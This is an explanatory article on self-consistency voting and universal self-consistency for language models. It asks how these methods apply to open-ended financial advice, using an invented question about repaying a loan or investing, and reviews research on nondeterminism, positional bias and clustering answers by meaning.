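# Self-consistency voting for open-ended advice from language models

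## Majority voting over sampled answers, and why advice does not fit it

Self-consistency is a method for getting a more dependable answer from a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A user asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for arithmetic and commonsense questions. Much of its appeal is that it requires no further training and no second model to check the first.

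Majority voting needs answers that software can count, such as numbers or option letters, rather than pages of advice. Yet many people now want advice from language models. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of the US adults surveyed had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months. It is an open question whether voting can work on such text at all and, if it can, whether the most common piece of advice is the one to follow.

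### Why a model's answers vary

A language model builds its response out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. In the standard rule, which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sets out, a token $i$ with logit $z_i$ has the probability

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

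where $T$ is the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters when the model picks each token. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text as input.

Suppose the model can choose between only two tokens, "repay" with a logit of 2 and "invest" with a logit of 1. At $T = 1$ the probability of "repay" is 73%. At $T = 0.5$ it is 88%, and it approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero. Two runs at $T = 1$ therefore have a 39% chance of picking different tokens, and each run continues from its own choice. A response that begins with "invest" will usually give reasons for investing, so one word near the start can decide the recommendation.

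At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so identical prompts should give identical text. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) qualifies this with "at least theoretically", and in practice the outputs can differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI laboratory Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. He got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

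He traces the differences to rounding. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result, and on a shared server that order depends on how many other requests the machine is handling. When He substituted routines whose order of addition does not depend on the load, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such rounding differences have negligible effects on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant effects on those between 0.2 and 0.8, so they matter most when no token is close to certain. Longer responses are also affected more because they contain more tokens, and advice tends to be long.

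Some models do not allow a temperature of zero, and Choukhmane and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 is one of them. Answers from these systems normally vary between runs, and self-consistency is an attempt to use that variation.

### Reasoning chains and the vote

A reasoning chain is the text in which a model works towards an answer before stating it. Jason Wei and colleagues proposed chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model a few worked examples so that it writes out its own intermediate steps, and found that this improved results on multi-step problems. Researchers usually combined it with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, and accepted the answer from the single resulting chain.

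Wang and colleagues give an example of how that goes wrong. Henry rides 60 miles and stops twice, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem asks how far he rode between the stops. The greedy chain subtracted 20 from 60 and ended at 40. Two chains drawn at random both ended at 25, though their wording and arithmetic differed. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20 from that.

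Self-consistency puts a vote in place of the single greedy chain. One begins by drawing $N$ complete responses, or samples, from the model for the same prompt, each with its own reasoning chain. A small piece of software, the parser, then extracts the final answer from each sample. The worked examples in the original prompts all closed with the phrase "The answer is", the model's responses mostly followed suit, and for arithmetic the parser took the first number after the phrase. The last step is to count. With $a_i$ for the final answer of sample $i$, the method returns

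$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 when sample $i$ ends in the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for $a$. The $\arg\max$ then picks the modal answer, the one with the most votes. To win, an answer needs only a plurality (the largest share of the votes, however small), not a majority (more than half). Researchers use "majority voting" for both, which matters little for arithmetic but more when the votes split several ways.

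Wang and colleagues describe the vote as "marginalizing out" the reasoning. The phrase comes from probability theory. On each run the model produces a pair, a chain $r$ and an answer $a$, and many chains can lead to the same answer. The total probability of an answer to the question $q$ is the sum over all the chains that reach it:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid q)$$

An answer's total probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the reasoning chains that lead to it. Nobody can list every possible chain, but the answer's share of the votes estimates this total. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) presents self-consistency this way.

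The distinction between a probable chain and a probable answer explains why the vote can beat greedy decoding. Imagine that one chain has a probability of 10% and leads to 40, while a hundred other chains, each with a probability of 0.5%, lead to 25. Greedy decoding may well follow the first chain. Yet the model arrives at 25 five times as often as at 40, and a vote over enough samples will find that out. (Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its chain, and the best version did about as well as a plain count.)

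Majority voting counts only the final answers, so it works even when the reasoning chains are hidden. In 2022 the chain was part of the visible response, but some current models hide it. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users cannot turn off that model's thinking, and by default they receive thinking blocks without text.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested four models: UL2 (20 billion parameters), LaMDA (137 billion), GPT-3 (175 billion, in two versions) and PaLM (540 billion). Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. For each question, they drew 40 samples at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model, and took the vote. They ran the whole procedure 10 times and averaged the accuracy. The baseline was one greedy chain from the same prompt. Two of their benchmarks, GSM8K and StrategyQA, show the range of the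 results. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and StrategyQA of yes-or-no questions such as whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States.

| Model | GSM8K, greedy chain | GSM8K, vote of 40 | StrategyQA, greedy chain | StrategyQA, vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6% | 23.4% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
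| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

The standard deviation across runs was at most half a point, so random variation in sampling does not explain a rise from 56.5% to 74.4%. Most of the gain usually came from the first five or ten samples. Voting cannot help if a model never reaches the right answer. The weakest model gained the least on GSM8K, and it scored zero with and without voting on a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of four words.

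Chat assistants normally give users a random sample rather than a greedy chain, and a single random sample can score lower. On a set of algebra problems, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding but averaged 19.7% with single random samples. For that model at least, the table's comparison with greedy decoding understates how much voting improves on an ordinary single response.

These figures are out of date, because stronger models leave fewer errors for a vote to correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a mathematics benchmark from 98% to 99.6% by drawing 15 samples instead of one. The study was small, and Loo had a second model pick the most consistent answer, whereas Wang and colleagues counted the answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 97.4% of 77 questions from the US law school admission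 test, both with one sample and with a vote of five. In a larger set of 1,037 questions, the vote corrected 18 wrong answers and didn't overturn any right ones. When GPT-5 was wrong, it typically gave the same wrong answer all five times.

### What the vote relies on

Logic does not guarantee that the most common answer is right. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning, even when they are diverse, tend to agree in their final answer more than incorrect ones do. For example, every sound method of solving the problem about Henry's ride gives 25, while different misreadings mostly give different numbers.

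The hypothesis matters because voting favors the right answer only when it is more frequent than any single wrong answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its samples. If the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each gets about 10%, and with enough samples the right answer wins almost every time, although most of the samples are wrong. If the 60% all give the same wrong answer, that answer wins. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so voting helps only when the model is right more than half the time. With five votes, a 60% chance of being right per sample becomes 68%, and a 40% chance becomes 32%.

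Wang and colleagues found some support for their idea on GSM8K, where accuracy was higher when a larger share of samples agreed with the winning answer. They suggested that low agreement could be a sign that the model is unsure. Later evidence is more mixed. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) estimated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide, using two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off while everything else stays the same. Reasoning makes a model wrong less often but makes its remaining errors more alike. On a mathematics benchmark, the probability that the smaller model's wrong answers coincided was 38% with reasoning off and 51% with it on, and it rose in all ten combinations of benchmark and model size.

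Voting still helped the reasoning models among the eight in the study, but they gained only 1.1 percentage points on that benchmark, compared with 3.5 for the others. Althoubi rejects the comparison because the reasoning models had much less room to improve, and both groups closed about a quarter of their distance from a perfect score. The hypothesis seems to hold generally, but with exceptions, some of them serious. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), for example, voting lowered the accuracy of two small models on most of the hard science questions.

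Wang and colleagues base self-consistency voting on the idea that different ways of thinking can lead to a problem's "unique correct answer", and they restrict it to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set. They say it could in principle extend to open text, given a good measure of whether two responses agree or contradict each other, but they do not propose one.

### A question without a final answer

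An invented example shows how much that missing measure has to handle. Someone writes to a model, "I have £20,000 saved and a £12,000 loan at 5%. Repay or invest?" Ten samples, A1 to A10, give the following advice.

| Samples | Advice |
|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Repay the loan in full, because this is a certain 5% return |
| A3, A4 | Repay the loan in full, for the sake of being free from debt |
| A5, A6, A7 | Invest and repay nothing early, because the expected return is higher |
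| A8, A9 | Keep a cash reserve and repay part of the loan |
| A10 | Repay half the loan and invest the rest |

Real responses would each run to several paragraphs, with caveats. The table summarises them, which the parser of 2022 could not do. They contain no short final answer to extract. The advice in A8 has two parts, a sum to hold back and a sum to repay. Even A1, which looks simple, leaves £8,000 after the loan is repaid, and what to do with that money is part of the advice too.

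One workaround is to require an answer that software can read. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, described real households to seven current models and had them return a single number, the percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks. When they sent the same prompt twice, the number changed by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Choukhmane and colleagues let GPT-5.2 reply in prose and had a second model translate the prose into numbers. Over five runs of the same prompt, the recommended share of equities had a median standard deviation of 6.5 points, which would put two typical runs about 7 points apart. When the second model translated one fixed piece of advice five times, the figure was 1.6 points, so most of the variation came from the advice itself.

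The two studies show that one can turn financial advice into figures, but they used different models and prompts, so their results do not show that asking for a number makes a model's answers more consistent. A figure for the share of the loan to repay would represent A1 or A5 well enough, but it would omit the cash reserve, which is half of the advice in A8 and A9, and the reasons given in every answer.

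If the answers stay in prose, the vote needs a sameness rule, which decides when two differently worded answers count as one. The formula for the vote already contains such a rule in the equals sign between $a_i$ and $a$. The rule is easy to overlook when the answers are numbers, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* calls the comparison "trivial" for option letters. But A1 and A3 recommend the same action for different reasons. Someone who wants to know only what to do would count them as one answer, while someone who wants to know why would count them as two, and this choice may change the result of the vote.

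Researchers face this problem as soon as they move beyond structured benchmarks. For its voting baselines, *PoTRE* (2026) used exact string matching where answers had a fixed form. This was not enough for a benchmark of free-form finance questions, so it used a language model to identify the most common answer. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) treats the meaning of agreement between answers with no canonical form as an open question.

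Advice also often lacks a single right answer, which is a problem even when the answers can be counted. Henry's stops are 25 miles apart no matter who asks, but whether to repay or invest depends on how secure the person's income is, how soon they will need the money and how they would take a loss. None of these details are in the question, and A1 may be sound advice for one person and A5 for another. The right choice also depends on future returns, which nobody knows. Clearing the loan is certain to save about £600 of interest over a year, while investing the same £12,000 could bring in more than that or lose money.

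This undermines the hypothesis behind the vote. If sound reasoning from different assumptions leads to different advice, correct chains disagree just as incorrect ones do. The votes then partly reflect how often the model assumes a cautious client rather than a bold one, which depends on the model and its training and has little to do with the person who asked. Voting may still filter out a stray sample that is plainly wrong, such as one that miscalculates the interest.

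The missing information can matter more than the randomness that voting smooths out. In the audit by Bakshi and colleagues, households had twice answered a question about their willingness to take risks, two years apart. Where the answers differed, replacing the first with the second in the prompt, with all other facts unchanged, moved the recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 points. Drawing more samples does not reduce this swing, because every sample starts from the same prompt. In a scripted test where the client corrected their answer after one clarifying question, the swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. For the person with the £20,000, being asked about their job and how they feel about risk might help more than a vote over ten samples.

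### Two opposite ways for the count to fail

If votes are counted using the exact character match that works for numbers, A1 to A10 will probably get one vote each and tie for first place, because no two responses of several paragraphs are likely to have identical wording. Breaking the tie at random is then equivalent to the single-sample baseline, but takes ten times as much computation.

A loose rule fails in the opposite way, by counting all the answers as the same. If two responses match whenever both propose a sensible use for the savings given the loan, all ten samples fall into one cluster, a group that the rule treats as one answer, and that cluster wins all ten votes. But the person needs a single response, and picking one at random from the cluster is the same as the single-sample baseline. The pick could be A1 or A5, which recommend opposite things, and either would appear to have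 unanimous support.

The real data in He's 1,000 texts about Feynman show both failures. Under exact matching there are 80 different answers, and the winner has 7.8% of the votes. Under a rule that compares only the city where Feynman was born, all 1,000 texts agree, since Queens is part of New York City. The texts are the same under both rules, so agreement can't be read as a measure of the model's confidence. For the question about the loan, exact matching gives 10% agreement and the loose rule gives 100%, and neither figure measures how sure the model is.

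Most methods for voting on open text try to find a grouping rule that is neither too strict nor too loose. But even a good rule will produce a single cluster when the samples all give the same advice. On the law school questions, GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five samples 97.4% of the time. Advice from a model that consistent would differ between samples mostly in phrasing. Tightening the rule until the cluster broke up would then sort the samples by wording, and the count would move back towards ten answers with one vote each.

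## Asking the model to pick its most consistent answer

Universal self-consistency (USC) puts all of a model's samples in one prompt and asks the model to pick the one that agrees most with the rest, so no one has to write a rule for when two answers count as the same. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* to extend self-consistency to free text. They assumed that a model can judge whether answers agree more easily than whether they are right.

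### How the method works

USC begins like ordinary self-consistency, with $N$ samples for the same prompt. Software numbers the samples from 0 and pastes them into a new prompt, below the original question. The prompt ends with the instruction "Select the most consistent response based on majority consensus" and asks the model to start its reply with the number of that response. The model has to write only one line, although the prompt it reads is long. Software then returns the sample with that number to the user, word for word.

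The instruction does not define "consistent". One example in the paper is the question of where people drink less coffee than in Mexico. Three of the responses list Japan, China and the United Kingdom; Japan, China and India; and Japan, China, Saudi Arabia and India. According to Chen and colleagues, the model picks the response whose countries recur most often across the candidates. Among these three, that description fits Japan, China and India, because each of the other lists includes a country that appears nowhere else. But the rule could also mean adding up the appearances of each country instead of averaging them, which would favor the list of four because it is longer.

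It is less clear which of the ten answers about the £12,000 loan is most consistent. If the model compares overall recommendations, it should pick one of A1 to A4, the four samples that recommend repaying in full. If it looks for shared elements, as in the coffee example, it could also pick A10, which advises repaying half and investing the rest. No other sample proposes that split, but A10 shares something with every sample that recommends repaying any of the loan and every sample that recommends investing. The prompt permits both readings, and the user cannot see which one the model followed.

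### The results of 2023

Chen and colleagues tested PaLM 2-L and gpt-3.5-turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed, usually with eight samples per question. They compared USC with a greedy answer and with a single-sample baseline, one of the eight samples picked at random. Where software could extract a final answer, they also compared it with the ordinary vote. MATH is a set of high-school competition problems, and TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test whether a model's free-text answers are truthful. The last column shows the score of a picker that always chooses the best of the eight samples.

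| Benchmark and model | Greedy | Random sample | Ordinary vote | USC | Perfect picker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PaLM 2-L | 85.7% | 82.9% | 90.4% | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| GSM8K, gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.4% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 77.8% | not reported |
| MATH, PaLM 2-L | 30.8% | 28.0% | 37.9% | 37.4% | 57.2% |
| MATH, gpt-3.5-turbo | 33.2% | 26.3% | 38.0% | 38.1% | not reported |
| TruthfulQA, PaLM 2-L | 62.1% | 62.9% | not applicable | 67.7% | 93.8% |
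| TruthfulQA, gpt-3.5-turbo | 79.8% | 80.6% | not applicable | 82.5% | 94.9% |

On the math problems, USC scored within a point of the ordinary vote without using a parser. On two programming benchmarks, the usual method runs the sampled programs and groups those with the same output. USC scored within 0.3 points of that method by reading the code alone, which suggests the model could recognize agreement between texts that looked different.

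The TruthfulQA results matter more for advice, because ordinary voting cannot handle those answers. USC beat a randomly chosen sample by 4.8 points with PaLM 2-L and by 1.9 points with gpt-3.5-turbo, and the smaller gain amounts to about 15 questions. A version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings scored the answers, and it matches human judgment only 90 to 95% of the time. Given PaLM 2-L's eight samples per question, a perfect picker would have returned a truthful answer for 93.8% of the questions, while USC returned one for 67.7%. Like an ordinary vote, USC passes over a truthful answer when most samples share the same falsehood.

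Drawing more samples had mixed effects. Scores on TruthfulQA kept rising with the number of samples, but scores on summaries of television episodes stopped improving after five, and accuracy on GSM8K fell when Chen and colleagues went from 8 samples to 16. They suspect that the model handled the longer prompt poorly and could not count reliably, problems that an ordinary vote does not have.

Asking for the most detailed response instead of the most consistent one raised the ROUGE-1 score for summaries of government reports from 40.2 to 42.4, compared with 38.8 for greedy decoding. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by an expert. BERTScore, which is meant to compare meaning, rose by only 0.4 points on the reports and not at all on the television episodes. Selecting for detail doesn't measure agreement, so the gain can't be attributed to voting. Detail would also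 be a poor criterion for the loan question, where the model could choose one long, specific case for investing over four short recommendations to repay.

### Is agreement easier to judge than correctness?

Software can count the votes on math problems, so Chen and colleagues could check whether USC picks the most common answer. They compared its picks with the winners of the ordinary vote. The two methods matched more often than either was right, and the researchers conclude that consistency is easier to measure than correctness. In many of the mismatches, the two picks were tied for the most votes. The match rate was lower with 16 samples than with 8.

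This comparison is weak because a picker that chose at random would also pass it. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) drew ten samples per question from three newer models and measured how often a pick fell in the group of samples that shared the most common answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a random pick did so 64.2% of the time, although a single sample was correct only 39.4% of the time. Beating single-sample accuracy is therefore no evidence of skill, and a picker should be compared with a random pick instead.

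| Model | Accuracy, single sample | Accuracy, ordinary vote | Accuracy, USC | Random pick in largest group (MATH) | USC pick in largest group (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3% | 72.2% | 67.7% | 64.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 77.1% | 75.4% | 84.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4% | 82.7% | 82.5% | 83.7% | 91.1% |

The accuracy columns average six benchmarks with short answers. USC beat a random pick on MATH with all three models, so the models recognized agreement to some extent. But Llama-3.1-8B avoided less than a quarter of the misses that a random pick would make, and Llama-3.3-70B avoided a little under half. USC nearly matched an ordinary vote with Llama-3.3-70B, as it had in 2023, but not with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 86.2% on GSM8K with USC and 92.2% with an ordinary vote. On free-text answers to TruthfulQA, USC raised truthfulness by 4.3 points for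 the smaller Llama and 2.6 for the larger, and lowered it by half a point for Qwen3-8B.

Chen and colleagues found cases where USC picked a correct answer that was not the most common one, and Oh and Lee attribute such picks to the model's own reasoning about the question. This helps in arithmetic, but in the loan example the pick would partly reflect which advice the model prefers, while the user would take it for the consensus of ten samples.

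Such preferences may be unreliable. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing a good answer. In *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini scored 38.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when it picked one of three samples, compared with 41.1% for a single greedy answer. On open-ended instructions, picking raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 48.0% to 50.2%. Letting the model write a new answer with the three samples in view worked better on both, at 42.2% and 55.9%. However, a newly written answer is no longer a vote, and it can contain advice that none of the samples gave.

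A model's preference for its own writing is less of a concern in USC. All the candidates come from the same model, so a general preference of this kind would not favor one over another. Shared mistakes are more serious, because the error that leads a model to write a bad argument may also lead it to choose an answer containing that argument.

### The order of the samples

A model's choice from a list may depend on the order of the items. Chen and colleagues tested this by shuffling the responses into five random orders and running USC on each. With PaLM 2-L, accuracy on GSM8K averaged 89.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and truthfulness on TruthfulQA averaged 68.3% with a standard deviation of 0.6. They concluded that order had a minimal effect.

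Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, counted how often the chosen answer came from each position. GPT-4o mini wrote five candidate answers to each question, and Llama-3.1-8B chose among them with the USC prompt. If position and choice were unrelated, each position would receive about 20% of the picks.

| Benchmark | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
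|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition math) | 90.2% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 77.0% | 13.4% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 21.7% | 15.2% | 13.1% | 23.7% | 26.3% |

Average accuracy over seven benchmarks nevertheless barely moved when Lee and colleagues reordered the candidates, and stayed between 61.5% and 62.1%. The stable averages and the lopsided picks are compatible. Imagine a selector that always takes whatever stands first. Each shuffle gives it a fresh random sample for every question, so its average accuracy hardly changes, although order decides every single pick. A shuffling test that looks only at averages cannot detect this. (PaLM 2-L must have done more than take the first response, since it beat the random sample on GSM8K by about 7 points.)

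Lee and colleagues conclude that position often determines the choice more than content does. The 90.2% figure does not prove this by itself, because when most samples agree, the first one usually belongs to the largest group, and returning it is a correct answer to the prompt. Accuracy on MATH500 supports a milder conclusion, that the selector captured part of the benefit of voting. A random candidate was right about 75% of the time, compared with 77.8% for USC and 79.6% for an ordinary vote. Llama-3.1-8B is also a small model, and it was judging another model's text, which departs from the original design. On a benchmark about assigning people to teams, it failed to give a usable choice for 42.8% of the questions.

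On GPQA, the model's picks were spread fairly evenly over the five positions, but accuracy still ranged from 41.9% to 46.0% depending on the order of the answers. The difference is about eight questions out of 198, so some of it may be due to chance. A stable average doesn't help someone with one question about a loan, who needs the model to pick the same answer even when A5 comes before A1. Neither experiment reports how often it would.

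*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that order can change a model's choice in a simpler task, picking which of two texts it prefers. Each pair was shown in both orders, and the share of pairs in which order decided the choice ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. A preference between two good texts may be easier to sway than a judgment about which of ten answers is typical. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that order is harmless, so asking again with the samples in a different order would be a sensible precaution, though it requires another call.

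### Longer lists and stronger models

A candidate's position may matter more as the list grows. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models from several families shifted their picks towards earlier positions as the number of options rose, although the correct options were evenly spread. Its lists had up to 160 options, far more than the eight or ten in a typical USC prompt. But USC can also get worse with much shorter lists. It lost accuracy on GPQA when Lee and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 5 to 20, and *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* also found that it often got worse with more candidates.

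Long source documents are another difficulty. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, Byerly and Khashabi (2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, on summaries and questions about texts of several thousand words. Selecting from eight samples significantly improved results in only three of 56 combinations of model and dataset. On the government reports where Chen and colleagues had seen a gain, GPT-4o's ROUGE score dropped from 25.8 to 23.6. Byerly and Khashabi call their method USC, but they had GPT-4o choose the highest-quality response, not the most consistent one. Their results are evidence against letting a model choose in long tasks, but weak evidence about whether it can recognize agreement. The loan question is short, and only the ten answers would make the prompt long.

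Newer selection methods mostly pick the best answer rather than the most consistent one. *GenSelect* (2025) uses reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, to compare all the candidates and name the best. Its performance stayed stable as the number of candidates changed, so the decline seen with USC may not apply to models that reason before they choose. When there are too many candidates for the prompt, which can happen with more than 16 long solutions, the method runs a knockout tournament between smaller groups. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trains small reasoning models to select by rewarding them for choosing correct candidates. This training requires questions with known answers, so it does not carry over directly to advice.

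None of these experiments tests the original USC prompt on a leading model of 2026. The improvement from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B gives some reason to expect that such a model would recognize agreement better. Loo's result with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where a second model also picked the answer, supports this expectation, but the test gave very little opportunity for error.

### A pick without a vote share

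An ordinary vote produces a winner and a count, which can serve as a warning, but USC returns only the winner. If the model picks A1, the person with the loan sees a confident case for repaying it in full, with no sign that only four of the ten samples recommended this and three recommended repaying nothing early. The reply would have looked the same if all ten samples had agreed. The prompt's wording adds to the problem by asking for a "majority consensus" when votes of four, three, two and one contain no majority.

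*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses agreement among a model's own samples as a training signal, in place of known answers. When software can extract the answers, it counts the votes and gives no reward for a tie for first place, because there is no unique consensus. For free text it uses USC instead, and the selecting model picks one response even when the samples are evenly split.

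A user could ask the model to report a tally along with its pick, but would need to read all the samples to check it. The tally may also be unreliable, since Chen and colleagues suspected that the model's trouble with counting contributed to the drop in accuracy at 16 samples. They list the lack of a confidence measure among the limitations of USC and suggest that the model could sort the responses into clusters. This would allow vote counting again, but it would also again require deciding when two pieces of advice are the same.

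## Grouping answers by meaning

Researchers mostly group sampled answers using one of three rules. They treat two answers as the same if each implies the other, if their embeddings are close together, or if a language model puts them in the same group.

### Answers that imply each other

One text entails another if nobody could accept the first and consistently reject the second. "Repay half the loan" entails "repay some of the loan", but the reverse does not hold, since a person could repay a quarter. Under mutual entailment, two answers count as the same only if each entails the other. A natural language inference model, usually a small language model, can check this by classifying whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

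*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to factual questions with short answers. For example, when the question is whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in a Shakespeare play, "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" belong in the same cluster, and "Jessica" belongs in another. The longer answer also names the play, but the two are equivalent as replies to that question, so the comparison has to take the question into account.

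Ten samples form 45 pairs, and checking both directions takes 90 judgments. Forty samples would take 1,560. Lamb and colleagues still consider this a small amount of computation, because the inference model is much smaller than the model that writes the answers. They also report that standard inference models often fail to match "20" with "twenty" and often treat two nearby dates as the same date. They therefore converted numbers to digits and dates to a single format before clustering. Financial advice is full of sums, rates and dates, so it would need similar preparation.

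Earlier studies had found that mutual entailment produces consistent clusters on short factual answers, and a further check by Lamb and colleagues supported this. The method is harder to apply to long answers. A1 and A2 both recommend repaying the loan because this is a certain 5% return. But if A1 also warns about early repayment charges and A2 suggests checking the person's pension, neither text entails the other. Applying the rule strictly to whole responses would therefore tend to put each of the ten answers in its own cluster, as exact matching does. One could first reduce each response to its main recommendation, but the instruction for doing so would then determine much of what counts as the same answer.

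### Embeddings that lie close together

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. Software usually compares the embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$ of two answers by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(e_i, e_j) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_j \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two answers count as the same if their similarity is at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.8.

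This takes less compute than entailment, because the embedding model processes each sample only once and comparing the embeddings is simple arithmetic. However, a single similarity score does not show in what respect two texts are similar. A1 and A5 both discuss a £12,000 loan, a 5% interest rate and the return on investments, so their embeddings may be close together even though they recommend opposite things. A threshold high enough to separate A1 from A5 might also separate A1 from A3, which recommend the same thing.

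A similarity threshold also doesn't guarantee that two answers matching a third will match each other. Two numbers that equal a third must equal each other, but two texts can both resemble a third without resembling each other. Suppose the ten answers are arranged along a line in this order: full repayment (A1 to A4), the cash reserve with partial repayment (A8, A9), the half-and-half split (A10), and investing with no early repayment (A5 to A7). If two answers pass the threshold only when they give the same advice or are neighbors on this line, A1 matches A8 and A8 matches A10, but A1 does not match A10.

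Greedy clustering, a common shortcut, can make the result depend on the order of the samples. It takes the samples one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing cluster. The sample joins the first cluster it matches or starts a new one. If the software works from A1 to A10, A1 starts a cluster and A2 to A4 join it. A5 does not match A1, so it starts a second cluster, and A6 and A7 join that one. A8 and A9 match A1, and A10 matches A5. A1's cluster, which contains all the answers in favor of full repayment, wins by six votes to four.

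In the reverse order, A10 starts the first cluster, and A9 through A5 match it. A4 through A1 form the second cluster. The cluster that contains the three answers in favor of investing now wins six to four, although neither the answers nor the threshold changed.

Mutual entailment is transitive in logic, but a model that judges each pair separately may give inconsistent judgments, so the order of the samples can matter there too. Agglomerative clustering starts with every sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, so the order makes no difference except when distances tie. It still requires a choice of when to stop merging.

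### A model that sorts the answers

Another option is to describe the rule in words and let a language model group the answers. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) studied whether mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion affects the accuracy and confidence of medical answers. In one part, three models answered questions from the US medical licensing exam in free text, and GPT-5-mini sorted the answers into clusters.

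The grouping prompt has the model put two answers together if they express the same core clinical idea, such as the same diagnosis, the same drug or drug class, or the same management plan. Differences in wording, detail and explanation do not matter. Every answer must appear in exactly one cluster, which software can easily check. For the loan question, the rule might be to group answers that recommend the same use of the £20,000, whatever their reasons. People can read and change such a rule more easily than a threshold of 0.8.

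Even a detailed prompt can leave it unclear how to group some answers. Under this prompt, the model should group answers that recommend the same drug class but separate answers that recommend different drugs. These instructions conflict for ibuprofen and naproxen, which are different drugs in the same class.

Testoni and Calixto acknowledge that the task is "inherently underdetermined", since several groupings can be valid depending on the level of abstraction. They inspected 50 clusters by hand to confirm that the answers in each were similar. This check can catch answers that do not belong together but is less suited to finding clusters that the model should have merged.

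They argue that a reasonable grouping is enough for their purpose. They used the clusters to calculate semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings, rather than to choose an answer for a patient. Moving one sample to another cluster usually changes the entropy only a little, but it can change the winner of a close vote.

### How the rule decides the loan question

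The ten answers about the loan show how much can depend on the level of abstraction.

| Two answers match if they | Votes per cluster | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| propose a sensible use of the savings, given the loan | 10 | No particular advice |
| agree on whether to repay any of the loan early | 7, 3 | Repay at least part |
| recommend the same plan (repay in full, repay part, or invest) | 4, 3, 3 | Repay in full |
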